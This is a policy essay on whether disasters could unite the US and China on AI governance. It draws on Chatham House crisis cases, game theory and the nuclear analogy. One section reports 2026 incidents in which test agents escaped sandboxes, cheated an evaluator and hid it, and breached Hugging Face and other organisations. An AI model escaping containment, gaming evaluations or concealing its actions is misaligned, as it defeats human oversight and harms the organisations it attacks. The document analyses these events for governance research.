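In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether governments learn from such events. Congress was able to overhaul airport security within ten weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because earlier hijackings and bombings had already produced most of the ideas. So a disaster mainly helps people who have a proposal ready and have organised to promote it. But Birkland's evidence comes only from the United States, where Congress can pass a law by majority vote. An agreement between the United States and China would need the consent of both governments.

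### Three crises and Chernobyl

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study from March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues apply a similar idea to international agreements. They think binding rules for frontier AI are nearly impossible at present because the United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry through a treaty, and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential models and training methods. They expect this to change only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore, which would probably take a crisis. They don't want a crisis, but most of their recommendations are about preparing for one.

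Their first case is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue banks. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for coordination, and governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. New international rules made banks hold more capital. Poorer countries suffered too but had little say in the rules.

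The second case, WannaCry, was malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. An independent researcher stopped its spread the same evening. Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyberattacks, but Chatham House acknowledges that the attack led to very little international governance.

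COVID-19 shows that even a very deadly shock may not produce strong international agreement. The official death toll is more than seven million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments still competed for vaccines and blamed one another. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and the pandemic agreement its members eventually adopted left important commitments vague or non-binding.

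Chatham House concludes from these cases that four conditions must hold for a crisis to produce effective governance. The first is framing, which means people must see the event as a shared threat and not as somebody's isolated failure. Second, someone must have legitimate authority, so that others accept quick decisions. Third, channels for turning decisions into action must already exist, such as laws, forums or emergency procedures. Fourth, the main parties need aligned incentives, or they will undo the reforms once the emergency has passed.

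Three chosen cases can't tell us much about whether these conditions are right. The study selected the crises to show different kinds of response, then drew the conditions from those same crises. Only the financial crisis led to substantial international rules. WannaCry counts as a success because of what Britain did at home. It supposedly also clarified the norm that hospitals are off limits, but criminals still crippled Ireland's health service in 2021. That leaves one international success and one international failure, which differ in many ways besides the four conditions.

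The list of conditions also changes within the study. The study attributes the successful response to the financial crisis to symmetric harm, existing institutions, a clear understanding of the cause, and concentrated authority. Symmetric harm means that all the major powers suffer alike, but the harm in 2008 was less even than that. China's economy grew by about 9% in 2009 while those of the United States and Europe shrank. The pandemic hurt every major power and still didn't unite them.

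Chernobyl, which the paper covers more briefly, is better evidence because it involved Cold War rivals. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA, which committed them to report accidents that could affect other countries and to help one another in an emergency. The negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had already issued on both subjects. But the conventions set no safety standards for reactors. A 1994 convention did address safety, but it relied on countries reviewing one another's reports and included no penalties.

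Existing channels are therefore the best supported of the four conditions. They helped after Chernobyl and during the 2008 financial crisis, and their role fits Birkland's finding about proposals prepared in advance. The study's larger claim, that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone, is harder to accept as it stands, because the Biological Weapons Convention followed no famous outbreak and biologists restricted gene splicing before anyone had become ill.

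### What the AI companies disclosed

AI companies test how well their systems can break into computers, partly to find out how dangerous they would be in the wrong hands. The tests are supposed to take place in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past their network restrictions. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a thematic brief on the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that the agents also communicated between test runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They then compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for public use, all without a human directing the individual steps.

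The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. OpenAI didn't notice for days, and the FBI became involved. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

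The damage was small. The intruder obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal data, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted by Scientific American. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* adds that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of hacking ability. The agents were probably looking for the answers to a test they were taking.

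Fowler (2026) recounts in *Fragments* that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, where it found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

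Meta and Google then confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Later in September, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, news broke that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government website in June. Cory Alpert writes in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this raised for the first time the possibility that an AI system could commit a hostile act that no government had decided on.

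### Goals of their own, or poor security?

On 21 September the UN's scientific panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what its makers intended, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. He said all three had occurred together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

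In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the "default interpretation" was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, today's safeguards may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping these agents did not prove that humans could stop more capable ones.

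Many security specialists think the default interpretation explains most of what happened. Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, points out that the agents used methods long familiar from human attackers and that OpenAI's controls should have contained them. Fowler, a well-known writer on software engineering, compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory and holds the companies responsible. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objected to people describing the agents in human terms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, had drawn a large audience by describing three successive "AI civilisations" that sent secret messages and sacrificed members for the group.

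The objection to such language is fair, but the agents' behaviour can be worrying even if they did not form a civilisation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* offers a plainer explanation. Training rewards a system for succeeding at tasks, so it learns to pursue success, including in ways its makers never intended. On this account, Hugging Face was an obstacle to solving a problem, and the agents were not trying to harm it.

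The panel accepts both readings, which can both be true, but they imply different remedies. If the problem was an inadequate sandbox, companies can fix it with methods that banks and airlines have used for years. If training produces agents that cheat and hide it, a better sandbox helps only until an agent escapes that one too.

The evidence doesn't settle how much weight each reading deserves. Similar incidents at four companies make it hard to blame one careless team. But the companies had told these agents to attack computers, and an agent that then attacks the wrong one may behave quite differently when asked to book a flight. The attempt to deceive the evaluator is the best evidence for the panel's more serious concern, because poor security can explain how an agent escaped but not why it tried to hide its cheating.

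### Why the summer of 2026 was not a Hiroshima

In Birkland's terms, the incidents were weak candidates for a focusing event. The table compares Hiroshima with the Hugging Face breach and a third event that most people overlooked. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN broke the story in September. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that few people cared because they were preoccupied with rogue AI.

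| | Hiroshima, 1945 | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Chinese ship report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | One explosion | Weeks of activity in tests, then a three-day attack | One false report |
| Harm | A city destroyed, with perhaps 70,000 to 140,000 dead by the end of the year | Stolen credentials and a little data | None, though an armed clash was possible |
| Victims | The people of Hiroshima | Two companies | None |
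| Visibility | Truman announced it 16 hours later | Reported within days, with the culprit named on 21 July | Secret for months |
| Clear cause | One American bomb | OpenAI's agents, but people dispute why | A model's error that people failed to catch in time |

The breach falls short most clearly on harm and victims. Nobody died, and most people had probably never heard of the company the agents attacked. A large death toll isn't strictly necessary. The fallout from Castle Bravo killed only one fisherman, but it alarmed all of Japan because anyone might have eaten contaminated fish. The Hugging Face breach gave ordinary people no comparable reason to think they might be harmed.

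Limited damage can even reassure people. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged a manager whose project had narrowly escaped disaster almost as favourably as one whose project had gone smoothly. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people became more complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but more cautious when they saw it as one that had almost happened. The panel presented the breach in the second way. So did *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. The non-profit accepts that the incidents did no significant damage but warns against counting on that in future.

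The events still attracted a great deal of attention, partly because AI safety researchers had predicted something similar for years and were ready to explain them, much as seismologists had studied earthquakes before Congress asked them to testify. People inside the companies added to the alarm. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace. *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. Much of September's alarm was therefore about what insiders expected AI to do, and only partly about what it had done in July. Polls are needed to judge whether it changed public opinion.

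These advocates had an explanation ready but had not agreed on a proposal. Members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and a temporary halt to advanced development, while Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the companies and common safety standards among democracies. In 2026 Congress had several new bills that would do very different things, whereas after the *Exxon Valdez* spill it already had one that it had been fighting over for years.

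Applying Chatham House's conditions leads to a similar result. People disagreed about how to frame the incidents, as the argument over security shows. The companies' incentives had changed somewhat, since several of their leaders were now asking for restraint, but the American and Chinese governments had little new reason to cooperate. The known victims included American companies and an Australian government website, so Chinese officials could regard the incidents as a problem with American AI. One existing channel did work, because the scientific panel that the General Assembly had created a year earlier was able to publish an assessment two months after OpenAI's disclosure.

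However, the panel's authority soon came under attack. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. This gives any government that dislikes the panel's findings an excuse to ignore them, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. If anything, such ties would probably make the panel gentler on the companies, although critics also suspect people close to the industry of exaggerating how powerful its products are.

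It may be too early to judge whether the AI incidents of 2026 will produce agreement. The Chernobyl conventions took five months and the oil-spill law took 17. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

### Would a real disaster unite the rivals?

Garton Ash, a British historian who wrote about the subject from Silicon Valley in August 2026, considers Chatham House too optimistic. He puts the probability of some AI disaster at over 90%, but expects the competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to continue even after one as terrible as Hiroshima. He contrasts the commercial competition in AI with the development of nuclear weapons, which a handful of governments tightly controlled.

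Events in the weeks after the breach fit this prediction. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that a truce over AI was never likely when Xi visited Washington, because President Donald Trump believes that "whoever wins AI, wins". But the breach, in which a few credentials were stolen, is a poor test of how governments would react to an incident that killed thousands of people.

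Some past agreements count against Garton Ash's pessimism. The Soviet Union and the United States were still rivals when they set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis and when they backed the conventions after Chernobyl. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every country to cut off terrorists' money, and Russia and China voted in favour. These governments did not have to stop competing to agree on narrow measures that each wanted for its own reasons. Similar measures might be possible for AI. They would fall far short of the slowdown that Garton Ash thinks is needed, so he could be right about the slowdown and still too gloomy about smaller agreements.

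His point about companies is weaker than it was in August. Amodei's essay and Altman's speech suggest that some competitors would accept limits if their rivals had to accept them too. But leaders who expect to help write the rules may have mixed motives. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) urges people to take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

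A disaster might even speed up the race. Stalin responded to Hiroshima with a crash programme to build his own bomb. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 hurt nobody, but within a year the United States had founded NASA and expanded its missile programmes. Even the Cuban missile crisis had this effect. Afterwards, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet missile force grew enormously over the following decade, although some of the missiles were already in development before the crisis.

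Fear could also lead to bad decisions. Ferguson (2026) exaggerates in *AIpocalypse Now* by claiming that the chance of a rational decision about an issue drops to zero once everyone is talking about it. Congress passed a sensible oil-spill law while the public was watching closely. But a government attacked by an AI agent might not know whether a foreign state, a criminal or nobody had ordered the attack. If it guessed wrongly and retaliated, it would start a war before anyone could negotiate.

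The race argument is strongest for events that show AI doing what its owner wants. Stalin wanted the bomb because it worked, whereas no government wanted to repeat Chernobyl. An accident in which a system escapes its makers should, in principle, make others less eager to copy that system. But an AI accident can also make the technology more attractive by showing what it can do. The agents that escaped from OpenAI turned out to be capable hackers, and a defence ministry could easily take more interest in their hacking ability than in their escape.

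So the kind of disaster matters a great deal. If one government used AI to attack another, the most likely result would be an arms race, with each side blaming the other. Agreement would be more likely after an accident that hurt several major powers, provided that investigators trusted by all sides could establish the cause. The event most likely to unite Washington and Beijing is probably a terrorist attack, because both governments could condemn the culprits without admitting any fault. They might then agree quickly to keep dangerous systems out of terrorists' hands. Such an agreement would address misuse but could leave both governments free to keep building systems that neither can reliably control.

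## Why alarm about AI does not add up: theory and the comparison with the bomb

By the autumn of 2026, scientists, politicians and the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the companies kept competing, and so did the United States and China. Some of the warnings may have been insincere. But game theorists have shown that sensible governments can all fear the same outcome and still bring it about if none can count on the others to hold back.

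### Why private alarm is not enough

The philosopher David Lewis gave an early account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about why people keep to customs that nobody enforces. In a country where people drive on the left, most drivers would still keep left without traffic police, because the others do and expect them to. They don't have to think through these layers of expectation one at a time, because they have all watched the same traffic for years and know that everyone else has too.

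Seven years later the mathematician Robert Aumann defined common knowledge formally. He proved that if two people start with the same view of how likely an event is and then learn different things, their new estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge between them, because each person would treat the other's estimate as evidence and adjust. So if American and Chinese officials had common knowledge of how dangerous each side thought AI was and still disagreed, they must have started from different assumptions or distrusted each other's reasoning. Both are likely between rivals, and publishing more assessments may not change either.

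In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used common knowledge to explain ceremonies and advertising. In January 1984 Apple introduced its Macintosh computer with a commercial during the Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with other computers, so people had more reason to buy one if many others did. Viewers knew that tens of millions of others were watching. Apple could have reached the same people by post, but nobody opening a letter would have known who else had received one.

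A secret intelligence briefing about AI resembles the letter. If every head of government read one and believed it, each would still have to guess whether the others had read and believed it, and whether they thought anyone else had. A joint public statement, like the one Reagan and Gorbachev made in Geneva, would remove some of this guesswork.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two rival governments must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. If both restrain, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 4, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. Racing by either government also creates a probability q of a catastrophe in which each would lose L, so both lose qL on average.

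Let p be the chance, in one government's judgement, that the other will restrain. If it restrains, it can expect 10p − (1 − p)qL, since it faces the catastrophe only when its rival races. If it races, it can expect 12p + 4(1 − p) − qL, since its own racing creates the danger whatever the rival does. Restraint therefore pays when

10p − (1 − p)qL ≥ 12p + 4(1 − p) − qL.

Adding qL to both sides and collecting the terms in p gives p(2 + qL) ≥ 4, or

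p ≥ 4 / (2 + qL).

The table shows what happens when L is 20.

| Probability of catastrophe (q) | Both restrain | Both race | Lone racer | Lone racer's rival | Lowest p at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 0 | None: p would have to be 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 10 | −2 | 6 | −6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | −16 | −8 | −20 | 0.18 |

When q is 0, racing is better whatever the rival does, so restraint is irrational even though both governments would prefer 10 to 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When q is 0.1, restraint is only as good as racing, even if a government is certain that its rival will restrain itself. When q is 0.3, a government needs only an even chance that its rival will restrain itself. The game is then a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Each hunter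 prefers to hunt the stag, but only if the others will too.

In this example a government will hold back only if it both believes in the danger and trusts its rival. If it puts q below 0.1, no amount of trust will make restraint worthwhile. Even if it is certain that racing will end in catastrophe, it needs to see at least an 18% chance that its rival will hold back. Otherwise it will probably suffer the catastrophe anyway and might as well take the payoff of 4.

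Doubts about the other side also multiply. Suppose Washington puts q at 0.3 and thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing is equally worried. If Washington were sure that a worried Beijing would restrain, 60% would be enough. But a worried Beijing will restrain only if it expects Washington to do the same, and Washington sees only a 60% chance of that. The chance that Beijing restrains is then 60% of 60%, or 36%, so Washington races. Beijing may reason the same way, and then both end up with −2 when they could have had 10, although each believes in the danger.

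Promises don't necessarily solve this problem. Aumann pointed out in 1990 that someone who intends to break an agreement may still benefit if the other side keeps it. With q at 0.3, a racing government gets 6 if its rival restrains and −2 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise restraint even if it plans to race. A government can show its intentions better by doing something that would put a racer at a disadvantage, such as admitting inspectors.

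### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses a similar game. Two countries choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that neglects safety, and one of them is sure to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, both tend to speed up. When the risk outweighs the advantage, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour speed until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers. However, they assume that both countries start with the same information and the same view of the risks, so their model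 can't show how two suspicious governments would reach that point.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) do not think a race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a race would also make a great-power war and loss of control more likely, so both sides should prefer an agreement if they can trust each other to keep it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding such risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

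They disagree mainly about how probable a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with the prize. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If a catastrophe would be as bad as winning is good, its probability must be above 50%. If it would be nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if 99 times as bad, 1%. Several heads of AI companies have given probabilities of 10% or more, so by their own figures an agreement should be possible.

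Governments may weigh these outcomes very differently. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors warned in 2025 that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival, and compared this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the passage and share the worry. If a government thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, it will want much more assurance about its rival before it holds back.

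A government can also misjudge whether its rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, because it doesn't obviously talk or behave that way in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who attributes the story of a race almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States. But Chatham House reports that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion. A country can spend that much without aiming for superintelligence, but Washington might understandably suspect otherwise. If the suspicion is wrong, Washington could start a race by setting p too low.

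The worked example omits many other things. Its two governments choose once, while real governments make new decisions every few months and can punish a rival that breaks its word. It also leaves out companies and any option between full restraint and full racing. The United States took such an option when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while both countries kept building the weapons.

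The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is probably its least realistic feature. If a second racer raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.2, a government that already estimated q at above 0.1 should choose restraint no matter what its rival did. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* acknowledges a similar possibility, that a losing country's AI could also escape and cause the disaster.

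### Where a government's beliefs come from

Most ministers cannot estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system, so they rely on specialists. The political scientist Peter Haas set out the theory of epistemic communities in 1992. He thought the specialists in such a community share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Officials who face an unfamiliar problem turn to these specialists, some of whom then take jobs in ministries and international bodies. If members of the same community advise several governments, those governments may come to see the problem in the same way.

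Haas developed the idea by studying pollution in the Mediterranean. In the 1970s marine scientists and ecologists worked with the United Nations Environment Programme on a plan to clean up the sea. Governments where these scientists gained influence, such as those of Algeria and Egypt, came to support stronger controls. Algeria had feared that environmental rules would hold back its industry.

AI specialists meet only part of Haas's definition. They read the same research and use many of the same tests, but they disagree about how humans might lose control of AI and how likely that is. Some want to ban superintelligence, some want safety standards and some want no new rules. Many also work for the companies whose products they judge. According to Chatham House, the companies own most technical evaluations of how AI models behave, and few outsiders beyond a handful of government institutes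 can check them.

A weakness of Haas's theory is that governments choose their advisers, so it is hard to tell whether experts changed a government's mind or the government picked experts who already agreed with it. When specialists are divided, a government that wants to race can easily find a distinguished scientist who considers the danger small. An epistemic community would make such a scientist harder to find, but it couldn't tell the government whether its rival will hold back.

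### The bomb and AI, feature by feature

Theory explains how alarm can fail to produce restraint, but not why AI should be harder to agree on than nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover early attempts to control the bomb, military strategy, international agreements and the safety of power stations. Hatz found that people who make the comparison usually point to the scale of the possible harm and to both technologies having peaceful and military uses. They also tend to name the same differences: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and the world doesn't agree about its risks.

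The review covers only works in English that use nuclear history to advise on AI. It is a good guide to the views in those works, but it can't show how many specialists reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons altogether.

| Feature | The bomb after 1945 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible proof | Two destroyed cities | Break-ins during tests, with little damage |
| Agreed mechanism | Well-understood physics | Dispute over how humans might lose control |
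| Separable benefits | Partly, after long negotiations | Hardly: the same system can do good and harm |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Detectability | Rare materials that leave traces | Large computing centres are visible, but copied software isn't |
| Speed | 23 years from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | New leading systems within months |
| Trust in institutions | A new United Nations, soon divided by the Cold War | An older United Nations, with less American support |

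The polls and negotiations of 1945 and 1946 show that Hiroshima did not produce the "unified response" (Hatz's phrase) that three works in the review contrast with the disagreement over AI. Hiroshima did prove that the bomb worked, but no comparable event has settled whether AI could kill millions of people. Afina and Lewis wrote in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (June 2023) that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence, but they don't show that a more capable agent would cause a catastrophe.

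According to Rendall and colleagues, policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They add that this disbelief has one advantage, because a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously has little reason to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

**An agreed mechanism.** After 1945 a physicist in any country could work out roughly what an atomic bomb would do to a city, but nobody can do the same for loss of control. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI system for what it does without revealing why it does it, so a system can behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere. Some systems can also recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Two competent scientists can therefore reach different estimates of q from the same test results.

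**Separable benefits.** *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military uses, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich replies that governments had to negotiate the nuclear line, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been disputes about where it lay. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report met the same difficulty in drawing the line in 1946. France still separates plutonium from used fuel for its civilian reactors.

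Röhrlich is right that technology alone doesn't determine where to draw the line, but nuclear negotiators still had an easier task. Countries could give up enriching uranium and buy reactor fuel instead. The parts of a general-purpose AI system that people want are much harder to separate from the parts they fear. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy (AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, 2025), while people hope to use AI in almost every kind of work.

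**Ownership.** Governments built the first atomic bombs, but companies build nearly all leading AI systems. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 of 51 notable models from companies and two from governments. The companies also have far more money than their regulators. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud-computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Regulators can't match the companies' expertise and depend largely on what the companies choose to tell them.

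Private ownership makes a treaty harder to enforce, but not necessarily harder to reach. Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol even though private companies made the products it restricted. In 1946 the US government had full control of the American bomb project and still couldn't reach an agreement with the Soviet Union.

**Detectability.** Afina and Lewis explain that making a bomb requires rare materials that leave measurable traces. Inspectors can find very small amounts. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But chips aren't radioactive, smugglers have taken many into China, and anyone can copy a finished AI model.

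Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He proposes requiring the chips in very large AI projects to have built-in mechanisms that would let inspectors verify what the owners are doing. With some preparation, he thinks, most of the remaining problems would be ones that nuclear arms control has already solved. These checks would not cover every dangerous use of AI, and better software may eventually allow people to build powerful systems with fewer chips. Nuclear inspections weren't perfect either, since Iraq got a long way with a secret weapons programme in the 1980s.

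Detection can help even if nobody can force a cheat to stop. In the worked example, suppose early warning lets a government that has restrained catch up with its rival, so that it gets 3 instead of 0. With q at 0.3, it then needs only a 20% chance that the rival will restrain, down from 50%.

**Speed.** AI systems improve so quickly that diplomats could negotiate for a year about systems that no longer matter. Secrecy may not give developers more time. Toby Ord, in a 2022 study that Hatz summarises, found that Soviet spies had penetrated even the American bomb project. He concluded that ideas would leak from a secret AI project too, so rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work.

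**Trust in institutions.** Chatham House counts a "knowledge collapse" among the barriers to cooperation on AI. Trust in governments, news media and scientific bodies has fallen across the democracies over the past two decades, and people increasingly get their information from different places. This would make it harder for a government to convince everyone of a new AI danger. Trust was much higher during the Cold War. In 1958, when pollsters first asked, about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what was right most of the time. Even with that trust, the test ban talks that began that year took five years to produce a limited treaty.

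The other barriers Chatham House identifies are the deadlock between the United States and China, weak international institutions, and companies' advantage over governments. Many smaller countries, which might otherwise press for limits, are more eager to get access to AI than to regulate it. Only the companies' advantage is clearly new. The Baruch Plan also faced a deadlock between two great powers, in an institution that could not overrule either.

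### What critics say, and Hatz's reply

An article in AI Frontiers objects more broadly that the comparison with nuclear weapons misrepresents AI. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. The advantage from AI grows gradually with its quality, more like that from electricity or the combustion engine. The article therefore argues that governments should use existing bodies, such as those that set standards for aircraft and medicines, and that designing an "IAEA for AI" wastes time. It accepts that superintelligence might give one country a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Klyman and Piliero would also limit how governments use AI instead of trying to contain the technology, much as a 1972 agreement limited what American and Soviet warships could do near each other.

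Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ. Nuclear history gives people terms for discussing deterrence and arms races. It shows that governments once took radical ideas seriously, such as international ownership of uranium mines. People can also learn from its failures, and if a nuclear policy would not work for AI, it is worth finding out why.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison is worthless, but it doesn't address the complaint about lost time. Hatz also defends the comparison only as an aid to thinking. That defense gives no reason to expect governments to repeat with AI the path they took from Hiroshima to the treaties.

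Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the right form of governance depends on the kind of AI. Nuclear-style rules might suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Harmless systems could have rules like the internet's, and systems that are both dangerous and easy to obtain might need something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. By this test, the nuclear comparison fits loss of control of the largest systems fairly well, at least while they need enormous computing centres, but it is a poor fit for misuse of a model that anyone can download.

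### The prize for winning

The most useful nuclear lesson in the review may come from *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 RAND report by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues. As Hatz describes it, the report contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. The treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like and see how restraint would benefit them all.

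Their argument is about the prize for winning. In the worked example, suppose both governments come to believe that a lone racer would get only 8 instead of 12, because its rival could retaliate or catch up. Restraint is then rational when p is at least two-thirds, even if q is 0. So governments could agree to hold back without believing in a catastrophe, as long as they stopped believing that anyone could win.

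It is unclear whether AI offers such a prize. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the measures a country would take to protect its nuclear weapons. If he is right, the United States and China will remain able to destroy each other whoever wins the race, and winning it is worth less than many of its supporters think. But the governments would have to believe this, and they have no test that could settle it.

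### Which explanations hold up

The best-supported explanation for the lack of agreement among governments is that rivals can't trust each other to hold back. Distrust helped defeat the 1946 talks even though the danger was visible, scientists understood how the bomb worked, and governments controlled it. There is less evidence about AI itself, but Chatham House's account of American and Chinese objections to binding rules supports the same explanation.

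The value of AI is nearly as important a factor. AI's benefits are hard to separate from its dangers, so restraint seems to require giving up some of those benefits, as it did with fossil fuels. The European Union now puts less emphasis on AI safety, partly because it fears losing economic growth. The hope of a military advantage also makes the rivalry worse.

Disagreement among experts about how AI might cause a catastrophe probably matters too, but less. Biologists acted on thin evidence about the risks of gene splicing and mirror life, but they were giving up very little. Governments that are asked to give up a great deal will want better evidence, and disagreement among experts gives them a reason to wait.

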